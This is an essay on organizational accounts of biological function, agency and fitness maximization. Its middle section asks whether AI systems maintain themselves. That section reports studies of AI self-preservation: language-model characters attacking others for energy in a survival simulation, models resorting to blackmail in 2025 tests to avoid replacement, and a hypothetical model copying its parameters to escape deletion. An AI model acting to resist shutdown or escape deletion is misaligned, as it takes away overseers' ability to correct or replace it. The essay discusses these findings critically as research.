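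*Functions, organization and etiology* (Mossio and Saborido, 2016) explains why a loop of causes doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. The events form a chain in time. The heart helps to maintain the lungs, the lungs then help to maintain the heart, and the heart then helps to maintain the lungs again. The chain becomes a loop only when a biologist treats the earlier and later heart as the same heart and ignores the order of events.

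Some circular processes lack closure. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lake water evaporates into clouds that produce more rain. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts such cycles as teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014), because the water only changes form, while the slopes that channel it are formed by processes outside the cycle. A river does deepen its bed, but the cycle would continue if it didn't.

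### When a part has a function

According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, who leave artifacts for later work, a trait has a function if and only if:

- the trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system,
- that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
- the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

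A later version of the definition adds that the trait must make its contribution by acting as a constraint.

The second condition separates functions from things that are merely useful. The oxygen in the air helps keep an animal alive, but it has no function because the animal doesn't produce it.

A trait can have a function without being essential to life. People who lose their sight can survive by finding other ways to get food and move around. Mossio and colleagues describe this as a shift to a different "regime of self-maintenance" and hold that eyes have a function in regimes that involve seeing.

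Oddly, this flexibility means that if a man needs glasses to earn a living, his nose helps to maintain him by holding them up. Mossio and colleagues accept that this may be a "secondary" function of the nose, whose "primary" function, the one it has in the simplest regime, is to warm and moisten air. Heart sounds could also have a secondary function, because doctors listen to them. Since Mossio and colleagues also hold that it doesn't matter how often an effect helps, only the notion of a primary function has much chance of excluding lucky effects.

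### The candle flame

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat vaporizes wax and keeps the vapor hot enough to burn. The heat also makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. But people don't normally say that parts of a flame have functions. Mossio and colleagues explain this by arguing that a flame is not differentiated, because all its ingredients combine to produce a single pattern. A cell, by contrast, makes its own membrane, which keeps its molecules concentrated, and its own DNA, which serves as a template for replacing its proteins.

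In the 2009 account, a flame has closure but lacks differentiation. Mossio and Bich reserve "closure" for mutual dependence among several constraints, so in their terms a flame does not have it. A flame produces at most one constraint, its own overall pattern, which helps maintain the flame. They leave open whether it produces even that one, since some theorists think that outside conditions fully determine such patterns.

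Critics reply that a flame does have closure when described in more detail. The hot zone where the vapor burns drives a rising current of air and melts the wax into a pool. The current brings oxygen to the hot zone, and the pool supplies it with fuel. The hot zone, current and pool all keep roughly the same shape and position over a few seconds. They seem to be three constraints that maintain one another in different ways, much as the heart, vessels and lungs do.

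A defender could say that these are aspects of one pattern and not separate structures, but this is hard to believe of the pool, which is still there for a while after someone blows out the candle. The account has no clear rule for how finely to divide a system into structures, and whether the parts of a flame have functions depends on how one divides it. This problem is more serious than the account's reliance on time scales, because once a biologist has chosen a time scale, whether a structure changes over it is a matter of fact.

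### Norms without a history

Mossio and colleagues argue that closure also provides a standard of success. An organism's parts must work in certain ways, or the organism and its parts will cease to exist. They conclude that the conditions of an organism's existence are the norms of its activity. Since these conditions concern how the organism works now, the norms don't depend on its ancestors.

The account therefore implies that pumping is the function of Swampman's heart, although no earlier heart explains why he has one. Mossio and Saborido note that observing closure takes time, but they hold that an effect that occurs only once in the history of life can be a function. The first striped zebra's stripes would also have a function if they kept the animal healthier by reducing bites. The remnants of a cave fish's eyes have no function if they no longer help to maintain the fish, however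 strongly selection once favored eyes.

Malfunction is harder for this account to explain. Mossio and colleagues describe a malfunctioning trait as one that meets the second and third conditions but not the first. Read literally, their definition implies that such a trait has no function, as Cummins's account also does. To avoid this, they define functions for classes of systems. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning because its owner belongs to a class, such as humans, whose hearts maintain them by pumping. But Mossio and colleagues group systems by shared processes, and they count circulation as indispensable for humans. A patient in cardiac arrest no longer has circulation, so something else must make the patient a member of the class. If that is descent from other humans, the account still depends on history.

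It is also doubtful that a condition of existence is a norm. A flame goes out if it stops vaporizing wax, but nobody thinks it ought to have continued. A defender can reply that "norm" here has only Garson's thin sense, in which a thing can fail to do what it is for. But the 2009 paper treats closure as enough for norms and counts flames as having closure, which implies that even a flame has norms in some sense. The account still lacks a reason to regard an organism's continued existence as success and not just as one possible outcome.

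### From self-maintenance to goals

Mossio and Bich argue that closure gives organisms goals. The parts of a living thing tend to degrade, as Bich emphasizes in a later book, so an organism can exist only if it keeps repairing and replacing them. Its existence therefore depends on the effects of its own activity. Mossio and Bich conclude that we can legitimately explain the activity by those effects and regard the conditions of the organism's existence as its goal. They call this teleology intrinsic because the goal is the organism's own existence, whereas a knife's purpose is to cut other things.

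They think that feedback theories miss this difference, because those theories define a system's goal as the range within which it keeps some quantity, whether an engineer chose the range or the system needs it to survive. Closure explains why a body temperature of 37°C matters to a person in a way that a room temperature of 20°C does not matter to a thermostat.

This view goes back to Kant, who described organisms as things whose parts produce one another. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, he also thought the parts must conform to an idea of the whole, as the parts of an artifact conform to its maker's plan. He could not explain how nature alone would conform to such an idea, so he treated purposes only as a guide for research. Organizational theorists keep the mutual production of parts but drop the idea of the whole.

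In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces its own components. They denied that such systems have goals. They objected to theories that attributed the work of the whole organism to a genetic program, and thought that evolution over many generations could not explain how an individual works. Mossio and Bich answer that a system can have goals without a genetic program or an evolutionary history, because closure is a property of the whole individual as it now exists.

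Having a goal in this sense does not by itself make something an agent. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system's own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.
- Asymmetry of interaction: the system is the source of some of its interactions with its surroundings and doesn't merely undergo them.
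- Norms: the system regulates these interactions by a standard that comes from its own organization, so they can succeed or fail.

A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane, uses its own energy to turn its flagella, and adjusts how often it tumbles in a way that helps keep it alive. If a current carries it toward food, the movement does not meet the second condition, because the bacterium did not produce it. A muscle spasm comes from the animal but doesn't regulate anything, so it does not meet the third. Unlike Butlin's condition for agency, these conditions don't require learning, so a bacterium can be an agent even if all its responses are innate.

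### Traits that serve the next generation

Pacific salmon die after spawning. Their sperm and eggs do nothing to maintain them, so the organizational account seems to imply that sperm and eggs have no function. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the example of greylag geese, whose calls help their young by stopping them from trying to fly too early, but don't help the parents themselves.

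The philosopher Craig Delancey proposed in 2006 that such traits need a separate definition. On his view, traits can have functions either because they sustain themselves within one organism or because they help produce traits of the same type in another. In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) prefer a single definition. They treat parent and offspring as one "encompassing" system that maintains itself for longer than either lives. Sperm helps maintain this system, which in turn produces more sperm. They emphasize maintaining the whole system because a definition based only on a trait reproducing itself could give functions to a growing tumor.

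Artiga and Martínez object that the encompassing system is just a lineage. Donkey semen would then have a function because semen helped earlier donkeys reproduce, which explains why donkeys have it now. This account is etiological and makes the function of a particular donkey's semen independent of what that semen does. They add that hearts have helped maintain the donkey lineage too, so there seems to be no principled reason to base the heart's function on the individual donkey instead. If they are right, the organizational account loses its main advantage over the selected-effect account.

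Mossio and Saborido accept that their account is etiological in the sense that a trait's effects help to explain why it exists, but they deny that those effects must lie in the past. They identify the loop between generations in the same way as the loop between heart and lungs, by finding a repeated pattern of dependence, regardless of when each part of it occurs. They also deny that the encompassing system is a lineage, because what matters is which constraints maintain which others, not descent.

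This reply works better for hearts than for sperm. An animal normally has the same heart all its life, so we can naturally say that the heart helps to maintain itself. But a donkey's sperm and its father's sperm are different cells, and no sperm cell maintains itself by fertilizing an egg. Artiga and Martínez conclude that the account must treat all the semen in a lineage as a single scattered object, an idea they call "outlandish". Mossio and Saborido answer that the donkey's sperm and its father's only need to have the same place in the loop, whether or not they count as one object. But this means that a sperm cell that never reaches an egg has its function because of what other sperm cells do, which is close to what Mossio and Saborido criticize in the selected-effect account.

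Even so, the two accounts differ, because the organizational account doesn't require a trait to have done better than any rival. Semen would help maintain the encompassing system even if every donkey had always had equally good semen.

### Gas leaks and panic attacks

Garson objected in 2017 that the organizational account gives functions to too many things. He summarized the account as the view that, roughly, a trait has a function if its effects help it persist or multiply. By that standard, the gas leak that knocks out the scientist has a function. So does panic disorder, because each attack makes a person more nervous, which makes further attacks more likely.

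Garson's summary omits the conditions about the larger system. The leak helps itself persist, but it doesn't help maintain a self-maintaining system that produces it, so it has no function. Panic disorder is harder to exclude because it does occur in such a system. Rider replies that the attacks are merely a cycle within the person, and would have a function only if they helped maintain the person as a whole, which they normally don't. Rider adds that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's 2015 book explains why the disorder is a malfunction. The sense organs and nervous system regulate the heart and adrenal glands, and in a panic attack they respond to a danger that isn't there.

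Mossio and colleagues' 2009 definition weakens this reply because it counts a trait as maintaining an organization if that specific organization would not exist without the trait, even if the organism could survive by reorganizing itself. A person with panic disorder may arrange her whole life around avoiding attacks, and that way of life would not exist without the disorder. To exclude the disorder, defenders should require that a trait help keep the organism alive in its present way of life, not just that this way of life depend on the trait.

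### Closure as a model

Rider thinks that adding conditions will only lead to more counterexamples, and proposes treating closure as a theoretical model instead of a definition. Models are deliberately simplified. Carnot's ideal heat engine, for example, helped people understand the efficiency of real engines, though nobody intended to build it. On this view, it is unsurprising that closure also fits some systems that are not alive, and biologists should judge the model by whether it helps them design and interpret experiments.

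Rider's main example is a study of breast tissue by Maël Montévil, Ana Soto and colleagues. They modeled mammary cells growing in a three-dimensional culture of fibers under several interacting kinds of constraint, including nutrients and mechanical forces. The cells affect one another directly and by rearranging the fibers around them. Researchers can add or remove constraints to find out what each contributes to the form of the tissue. Rider also describes work that applies closure to the small ecosystems in bromeliad plants.

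This is a good reason to use closure in research, but it doesn't answer the objections to closure as an account of function. Mossio and colleagues proposed necessary and sufficient conditions for having a function, and the flame and panic disorder test those conditions. A model can help explain how tissue takes shape without settling whether the parts of a flame have functions. If closure is only a model, it is no longer an alternative to the selected-effect account of what makes it true that the heart is for pumping, so a biologist could accept both.

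## Whether artificial systems can maintain themselves

A bacterium that stopped repairing its membrane would soon cease to exist. On the organizational account, this is why food is good for it and poison is bad. A deployed language model doesn't seem to have anything at stake in this way, and several theorists have concluded that it has no goals of its own. Their argument has two premises:

- A system has goals of its own only if its activity helps to keep it in existence.
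- A deployed model's activity does not produce or repair its parameters or the hardware that runs it.

If both premises are true, nothing a deployed model does is good or bad for it. Butlin would reject the first, because on his account a system can get a goal from how it learned, whether or not it maintains itself. Whether the second is true depends on what we count as the system.

### The case against current models

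This concern is older than language models. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) asked how to build a system for which things matter to the system itself and not only to its designer. They argued that, besides the robot body many researchers had hoped would be enough, such a system needs "constitutive autonomy", which roughly means that it produces and sustains itself, and "adaptivity", which means that it regulates its behavior according to what its survival requires. They wanted to understand living minds more than to build useful machines, and they admitted that existing methods were poorly suited to the task.

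In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test ChatGPT against the conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped propose in 2009. They find that ChatGPT lacks individuality, because people and other machines maintain it and its own activity doesn't even directly affect it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

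They also find that ChatGPT has no norms of its own, because it does not break down if it fails to act and its loss function came from outside. They add that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when asked, but never notices one unprompted. This evidence is now out of date, since models that run tests and repair their code correct many mistakes without being asked. The main point still holds, because an uncorrected mistake does the model no harm.

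ChatGPT does partly meet the remaining condition, that a system be the source of its interactions, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. With memory and tools, it meets the condition more fully. Barandiaran and Almendros do not require an agent's body to produce itself chemically, because they also allow for self-maintenance above the level of metabolism. For example, a person's habits can sustain one another, and someone may act to preserve their identity as a philosopher.

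Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm always works on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, objective and data. He accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but denies that the simulation would be an agent. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. In computers, engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, and a program that simulates a cell repairing itself does not repair the chip it runs on.

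This is a good reason not to count simulated repair as repair. Jaeger goes further and says that putting the software in a robot would not help as long as it ran on an ordinary digital computer. That is less convincing, because the program could use the robot's arm to replace a failing chip and so help maintain its own hardware.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) also bases agency on closure but does not restrict it to living matter. In this theory, the structures that channel a system's processes wear out at different rates, and an autonomous system keeps rebuilding them. An agent must also anticipate trouble, changing its behavior in advance by using internal states that it maintains itself. A language model on its own does not qualify as an agent, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply or training. It could become part of a larger system that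 does these things, but then the agent would be the larger system.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose testing such claims by listing everything the candidate system depends on, including whatever outsiders supply, then disabling a part and seeing whether the rest of the system restores it.

### The parameters

A deployed model does not maintain its own parameters. If someone overwrites some of them, the model cannot restore them, and an engineer has to copy them from a backup. The file that stores them would last just as long if nobody ever ran the model. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as dormant until something calls them.

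During training, a model's activity does affect its parameters. Nisioti and colleagues discuss models that developers fine-tune on text the models generated, which sometimes makes the models worse. But changing parameters is different from maintaining them, and parameters normally need no maintenance because they do not wear out.

Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters toward zero during training. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and is trained to output 1 when given 1, so its loss is (*ab* − 1)². With a decay rate of 0.1 and positive starting values, both parameters settle at about 0.97. If someone then sets *b* to 0, training restores it, because *a* is still positive and so increasing *b* reduces the loss. If they set both to 0, neither recovers, because each parameter's gradient is zero when the other parameter is zero. The two parameters therefore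 maintain each other against decay for as long as training continues.

This comes close to closure. These two parameters do the same job, so the system is not differentiated, but the parts of a real network do many different jobs. An organizational theorist could object that the training code makes every repair and that the network does nothing to maintain the code. That is true, but organisms also depend on things they do not maintain, such as sunlight. The decay and the repairs stop when training ends, so a deployed model has no such loop.

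ter Horst and Zambrano (2026), in *Teleodynamic Learning*, built a small learning program on a related idea. Its rules gain "energy" when they predict correctly and lose it when they don't, and the program deletes rules that do badly. It classified iris flowers with 93.3% accuracy. ter Horst and Zambrano describe this as a form of closure, but rules that survive because they predicted well fit the selected-effect account better. They do not maintain the program that keeps track of their energy.

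### A robot that orders its own parts

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that maintains its own hardware. It runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a replacement, scans the part that arrives, and either rejects it as incompatible or swaps it for the old one. It can eject a faulty processor and run on its other two until a new one arrives. It also finds and replaces cracked pieces of its plastic shell.

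Nobody has built this robot, but Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building it with standard engineering. He argues that it would already be minimally autopoietic, or self-producing. He is arguing against the view that AI systems cannot be conscious because they are not autopoietic, and he also doubts that consciousness requires autopoiesis.

The obvious objection is that the robot buys its parts rather than producing them. Schwitzgebel answers that people also need vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. He adds that the robot could receive a leg in three pieces and join them, which would be a minimal kind of manufacturing.

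The robot's leg differs from food because it arrives as a finished constraint, whereas food supplies material for constraints to act on, such as the amino acids from which the body builds its own enzymes. This difference does not settle whether the robot maintains itself, because a person with a metal hip still maintains herself even though a factory made the hip. An organism can evidently include some parts made elsewhere, and the robot is an extreme case in which all the parts are made elsewhere.

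The definition of closure from the previous section favors Schwitzgebel, because it requires only that constraints help to produce *or maintain* one another. The robot's arm maintains the legs by replacing them, the legs carry the solar panel into the light, and the panel powers the arm. Critics could object that a new leg does not maintain the old one, but Mossio and Saborido cannot easily do so, since they hold that it is enough for a donkey's sperm and its father's to have the same place in the loop.

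Organizational theorists could therefore accept that the robot maintains itself, or they could require a system to produce most of its own constraints. The stricter requirement fits the word "autopoiesis" better, and joining three pieces of a leg would hardly satisfy it. Even so, the robot would have something at stake, because if it failed to replace a broken leg, it could not reach the light and would fall apart.

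Schwitzgebel suggests that even his desktop computer might count as maintaining itself, because it draws power, updates its software, repels viruses and sometimes causes him to buy new parts. This is much less plausible, because a computer's existence hardly depends on these activities. A computer that has been off for a year usually starts again.

### Survival in a simulation

A system can also act as if its survival were at stake when it isn't. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control characters on a 30-by-30 grid. A character used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from a food source, and died when its energy ran out. Characters could also share energy or kill others to take theirs. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

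In one test, Masumori and Ikegami started two characters next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, they told a model to fetch treasure, either by a safe route or across poison that they described in the prompt as deadly.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison |
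|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, which they attribute to the training text. In their account, people often write about staying alive, and a model that learns to predict their writing picks up the same decision-making habits.

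The explanation is plausible, but the results are less consistent than the word "instinct" suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but when energy was scarce it never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each test had only six trials. Models that refused to enter the poison may also have been interpreting the task sensibly, because a dead character cannot fetch treasure.

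Masumori and Ikegami take the effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o as a sign that its attacks came from a real survival instinct. The effect could equally mean that the model was continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggested.

Nothing happened to GPT-4o when its character died, whatever the models had learned. Acting to preserve oneself is therefore different from being maintained by one's own activity. An unconscious patient's body maintains itself, although the patient does nothing to stay alive. Conversely, developers could reward a model for avoiding shutdown, and it might then resist shutdown even though no part of it depended on its activity to survive. If the model escaped deletion by copying its parameters to another computer, its activity would have kept it in existence on that occasion, but a bacterium has to keep itself in existence all the time.

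The argument from fixed parameters is thus no evidence that a model will accept being shut down. In tests by Anthropic in 2025, models with fixed parameters resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

### OpenLife

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give language-model agents a real reason to preserve themselves. They had run six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026, and the project was still going when they reported on it. Two agents used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model that ran locally. The agents had long-term memory, tools and accounts on online services, but no assigned task. They woke on a timer. Each model call cost money from a budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

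The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running. From May 9 the researchers funded them with an allowance of $15 a day. The only income came from the first agent, sami, which compiled its essays into a short book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5.

People also created accounts, repaired failures and changed the software, often at the agents' request. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and used most of its daily budget returning to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

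The researchers also changed the agents' default instructions, which had described each agent as a personal assistant and told it not to "pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April they removed this clause and described the agents as artificial life instead. They also relabeled the assistant and user in the agents' records as "Self" and "Other". Afterward, a much larger share of the agents' messages were spontaneous, or sent when nobody had written to the agent in the previous fifteen minutes. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. The agents could also find out about the experiment, and some discussed it.

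Whether OpenLife meets the organizational account's conditions depends on which part of it we consider. Each agent has files describing who it is and how it should act, which the software adds to every new session. Without these files, the agent would lose track of its projects. The agent and its background processes also rewrite the files. Separate processes handle memory, perception and evaluation, so the system is differentiated. If we take the system to be the agent's pattern of activity, its files meet all three of Mossio and colleagues' conditions. They resemble the habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, which sustain one another without producing a body.

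This is a weak kind of self-maintenance, however. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) defines closure as a system's activity producing the conditions of its own existence, and warns against confusing it with feedback loops and recursive algorithms. An OpenLife agent can restore a damaged file from its records, but it cannot restore the model, the computer or the budget. Masumori and colleagues themselves claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

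The budget gives the agents a kind of stake, since computing costs money and a provider will not run a model for free indefinitely. But the researchers decided that running out of money would count as death, and they supplied more when the agents could not earn it. If an agent did run out, its files would remain intact and someone could revive it months later by paying, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down and cannot be revived with food.

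An agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing would have a better claim to maintain itself. It would still buy that computing from a company, but Schwitzgebel's robot also buys its parts. Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why their agents did not earn enough. The agents were much worse at finding work to support themselves than at doing work they were given, although this problem shrank as the researchers improved the software. Agents also have almost no way to earn money on the internet, partly because websites require a phone number or proof of being human, and this obstacle remained.

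### A company and its model

A company that sells access to a model comes closer to supporting itself. Customers pay for the model's answers, and the company uses the money to buy electricity, replace failed chips and employ the people who train the next version. The model thus helps maintain the company, which maintains the model. On the organizational account, answering questions could be the model's function in the company, as pumping blood is the heart's function in the body.

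Whether the company maintains itself is less clear. Its employees could work elsewhere, unlike a heart, which cannot live for long outside a body. If the company loses money, it depends on investors, as the OpenLife agents depended on their allowance. López-Díaz and Gershenson leave the status of such collectives open and hold that memory and coordinated planning are not enough to make an institution an agent. They also point out that a factory can build robots without maintaining itself, so a company's ability to build models does not show that it maintains itself.

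Even if the company does maintain itself, the goal of staying in existence belongs to the company, not to the model. The company may have to replace the model to survive, if another is cheaper or more capable, much as a body sheds old skin cells. The model would have a function in a system whose survival is at stake, but its continued existence would matter to the company only while it was useful.

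## Whether natural selection or organisms maximize fitness

A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, so staying in existence can't be its only goal. Many evolutionary biologists instead describe organisms as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring they can expect to have. Others describe natural selection as maximizing the average fitness of a population. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

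### Two kinds of agential thinking

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha uses "agential thinking" to mean describing an evolved thing, or natural selection itself, as an agent that pursues a goal. Wilson, in a review with the same title, notes that biologists may call a cactus's spines a strategy for surviving among animals that would eat it, although a cactus has no mind. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, illustrates the treatment of selection as an agent with the popular image of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating selection as one often leads to confusion.

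Biologists can treat an organism as an agent without crediting it with desires. For example, they may say that honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that such statements are about why selection favored the behavior, and that a bee does not really want anything. A goal in this sense doesn't depend on how an individual bee responds to obstacles or what it has learned, so it differs from the kinds of goals that Nagel and Butlin analyzed.

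### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement over a landscape. Each location is a possible genetic make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. If selection maximizes fitness, it should move the population uphill to a peak.

George Price's equation of 1970 gives the change in the mean of any trait over one generation:

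change in mean trait = (covariance of fitness and trait ÷ mean fitness) + (average of fitness × parent-to-offspring change ÷ mean fitness)

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second part covers whatever happens in transmission, such as mutation. In the earlier example, one animal in ten carries a variant that gives it 1.1 offspring for every one that others have. Mean fitness is 1.01 and the covariance is 0.009. Offspring always inherit the variant, so the second part is zero, and the share of carriers rises by 0.009 ÷ 1.01, from 10% to about 10.9%. Because the equation applies to almost any population, it does not show where many generations of change will lead.

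Natural selection lowers mean fitness in some models, including one that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher constructed himself. Yet his 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" seemed to show that selection maximizes fitness. The theorem states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that one can predict by adding up the effects of individual gene copies. Because a variance cannot be negative, many biologists took the theorem to mean that selection never lowers mean fitness.

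In 1972 Price proposed a reading on which the theorem is exactly true. Fisher had assigned each gene variant an "average effect", roughly the amount by which fitness would change on average if an individual had one more copy of it. On Price's reading, the theorem concerns only the change in mean fitness that would occur if these average effects stayed the same. For separate generations, it becomes:

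partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

The average effects usually do change, however, and the remaining part of the total can be negative.

### A peak with unfit offspring

People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anemia. Suppose that, in a place with malaria, the relative chances of surviving to adulthood are 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. When the variant is very rare, mean fitness is about 0.9. Selection then spreads the variant until it makes up one ninth of all copies of the gene. At that point mean fitness is about 0.911, the highest value possible if people mate at random.

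But most people at this peak do not have the fittest combination. About 79% of newborns have no copies of the variant, 20% have one and 1.2% have two. Selection cannot give everyone one copy, because people with one copy do not always have children with one copy. If everyone had exactly one copy, mean fitness would be 1, but a quarter of their children would have no copies and another quarter two, so mean fitness would fall to 0.775 in one generation.

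The Price equation separates the two processes that hold the population at its peak. The share of people with one copy is 19.8% among newborns and 21.7% among those who survive to adulthood, so selection raises it by 1.9 percentage points. When the survivors have children, the reshuffling of their genes lowers it by the same amount.

### Selection that lowers mean fitness

In the second case, an animal's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose asexual animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has none and the defector has 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each animal does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

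Suppose a population of cooperators has a mean fitness of 3. A defector that appears among them has 5 offspring, so defectors spread until they have replaced the cooperators, and mean fitness falls to 1. After the first defector appears, selection alone steadily lowers mean fitness, with no contribution from mutation or chance.

Fisher's theorem still holds at every step. When 90% of the animals cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, so the overall mean is 2.89. In the next generation, 84% cooperate. If cooperators and defectors had kept the same average numbers of offspring, this shift would have raised mean fitness by 0.112, the amount the theorem predicts. But every animal now meets more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.187. Overall, mean fitness falls by 0.075.

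Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four claims that people may have in mind when they say that fitness is maximized. The two cases give opposite results for all four:

| Claim | Sickle-cell case | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness is at a maximum when evolution stops | True | False |
| Selection reliably raises mean fitness | True | False |
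| Every organism has the fittest available trait when evolution stops | False | True |
| Selection reliably moves the population toward that state | False | True |

The last two claims are true of the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best response once everyone else defects, since a lone cooperator would have no offspring. Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization* that none of the four claims entails any of the others, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

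Even without social interaction, selection doesn't reliably raise mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a model in which fitness depended on two genes and each combination had a constant fitness. Mean fitness nevertheless fell over time, and evolution stopped far from any peak. This happens because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. Suppose variants A and B work well together, as do a and b, but mixed combinations have half the fitness. If half the population is AB and half is ab, random mating will give a quarter of the offspring a mixed combination (assuming one copy of each gene and no linkage between them). A variant can spread because its present carriers do well, even if it will do badly in the combinations their offspring inherit.

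### Whether the partial change is the work of selection

One could reply that selection always pushes mean fitness upward, but something else sometimes pushes it down harder. Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's partial change is the change due to selection in a constant environment. That environment must include the frequencies of other genes, since these affect how useful a given gene is. Birch objects that selection itself alters those frequencies, so it cannot act in a constant environment, and the claim that it would raise mean fitness in one has little content.

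The prisoner's dilemma supports Birch. The loss of 0.187 occurred because selection made cooperators rarer. Selection looks like a maximizer only if we attribute the gain of 0.112 to selection and the loss to the environment, even though selection caused both. High mean fitness is therefore not a goal of selection in the way that low training loss is the stated aim of a training run.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks that this debate misses why the theorem matters. In his view, the theorem shows biologists that the agent to consider is the individual organism and that its goal is its own fitness. It can do this without showing that organisms are perfectly adapted. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, biologists who treated the whole population as the agent would wrongly predict cooperation, while those who treated each animal as the agent would correctly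 predict defection.

### Inclusive fitness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that when relatives interact, organisms should behave as if maximizing their inclusive fitness, which adds to an organism's own reproduction its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an organism that gives up one offspring to help a full sibling raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, because three times one half is more than one.

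The egg-eating bees show how biologists get predictions from this idea. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers in her colony are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons but only 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. Eating a half-sister's eggs therefore tends to raise the worker's inclusive fitness if it leaves more food for the queen's sons. If the queen mates only once, the workers are full sisters and a worker's relatedness to a sister's sons is 3/8, so she no longer has this reason to eat the eggs. Biologists can test whether workers eat fewer of each other's eggs in species whose queens mate once.

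Such comparisons don't require any bee to behave perfectly. Gardner emphasizes that biologists use an optimum to work out how traits should differ between organisms in different circumstances, and accept that no real trait is exactly at its optimum. This is a good defense of the method, but a successful prediction about egg-eating is evidence only about that trait.

Groups can also count as agents on Gardner's view, but only if there is little or no selection within them. If the animals in the prisoner's dilemma always met members of their own clone, cooperators would have 3 offspring and defectors 1, so cooperation would spread. What was best for each animal would also be best for its group, and biologists would make the same predictions whichever they treated as the agent.

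### Grafen's links

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give a general justification for treating organisms as maximizers, in his Formal Darwinism project. He borrows a description of rational choice from economics, in which an agent chooses the option that gives the highest value of some quantity. For Grafen, the options are the traits available to an organism and the quantity is its fitness.

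He connects this picture to the Price equation with two technical notions. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would be expected to change in frequency. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favor some available trait were it present in the population. In 2002 he proved four links:

- If every organism has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
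- If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in every gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
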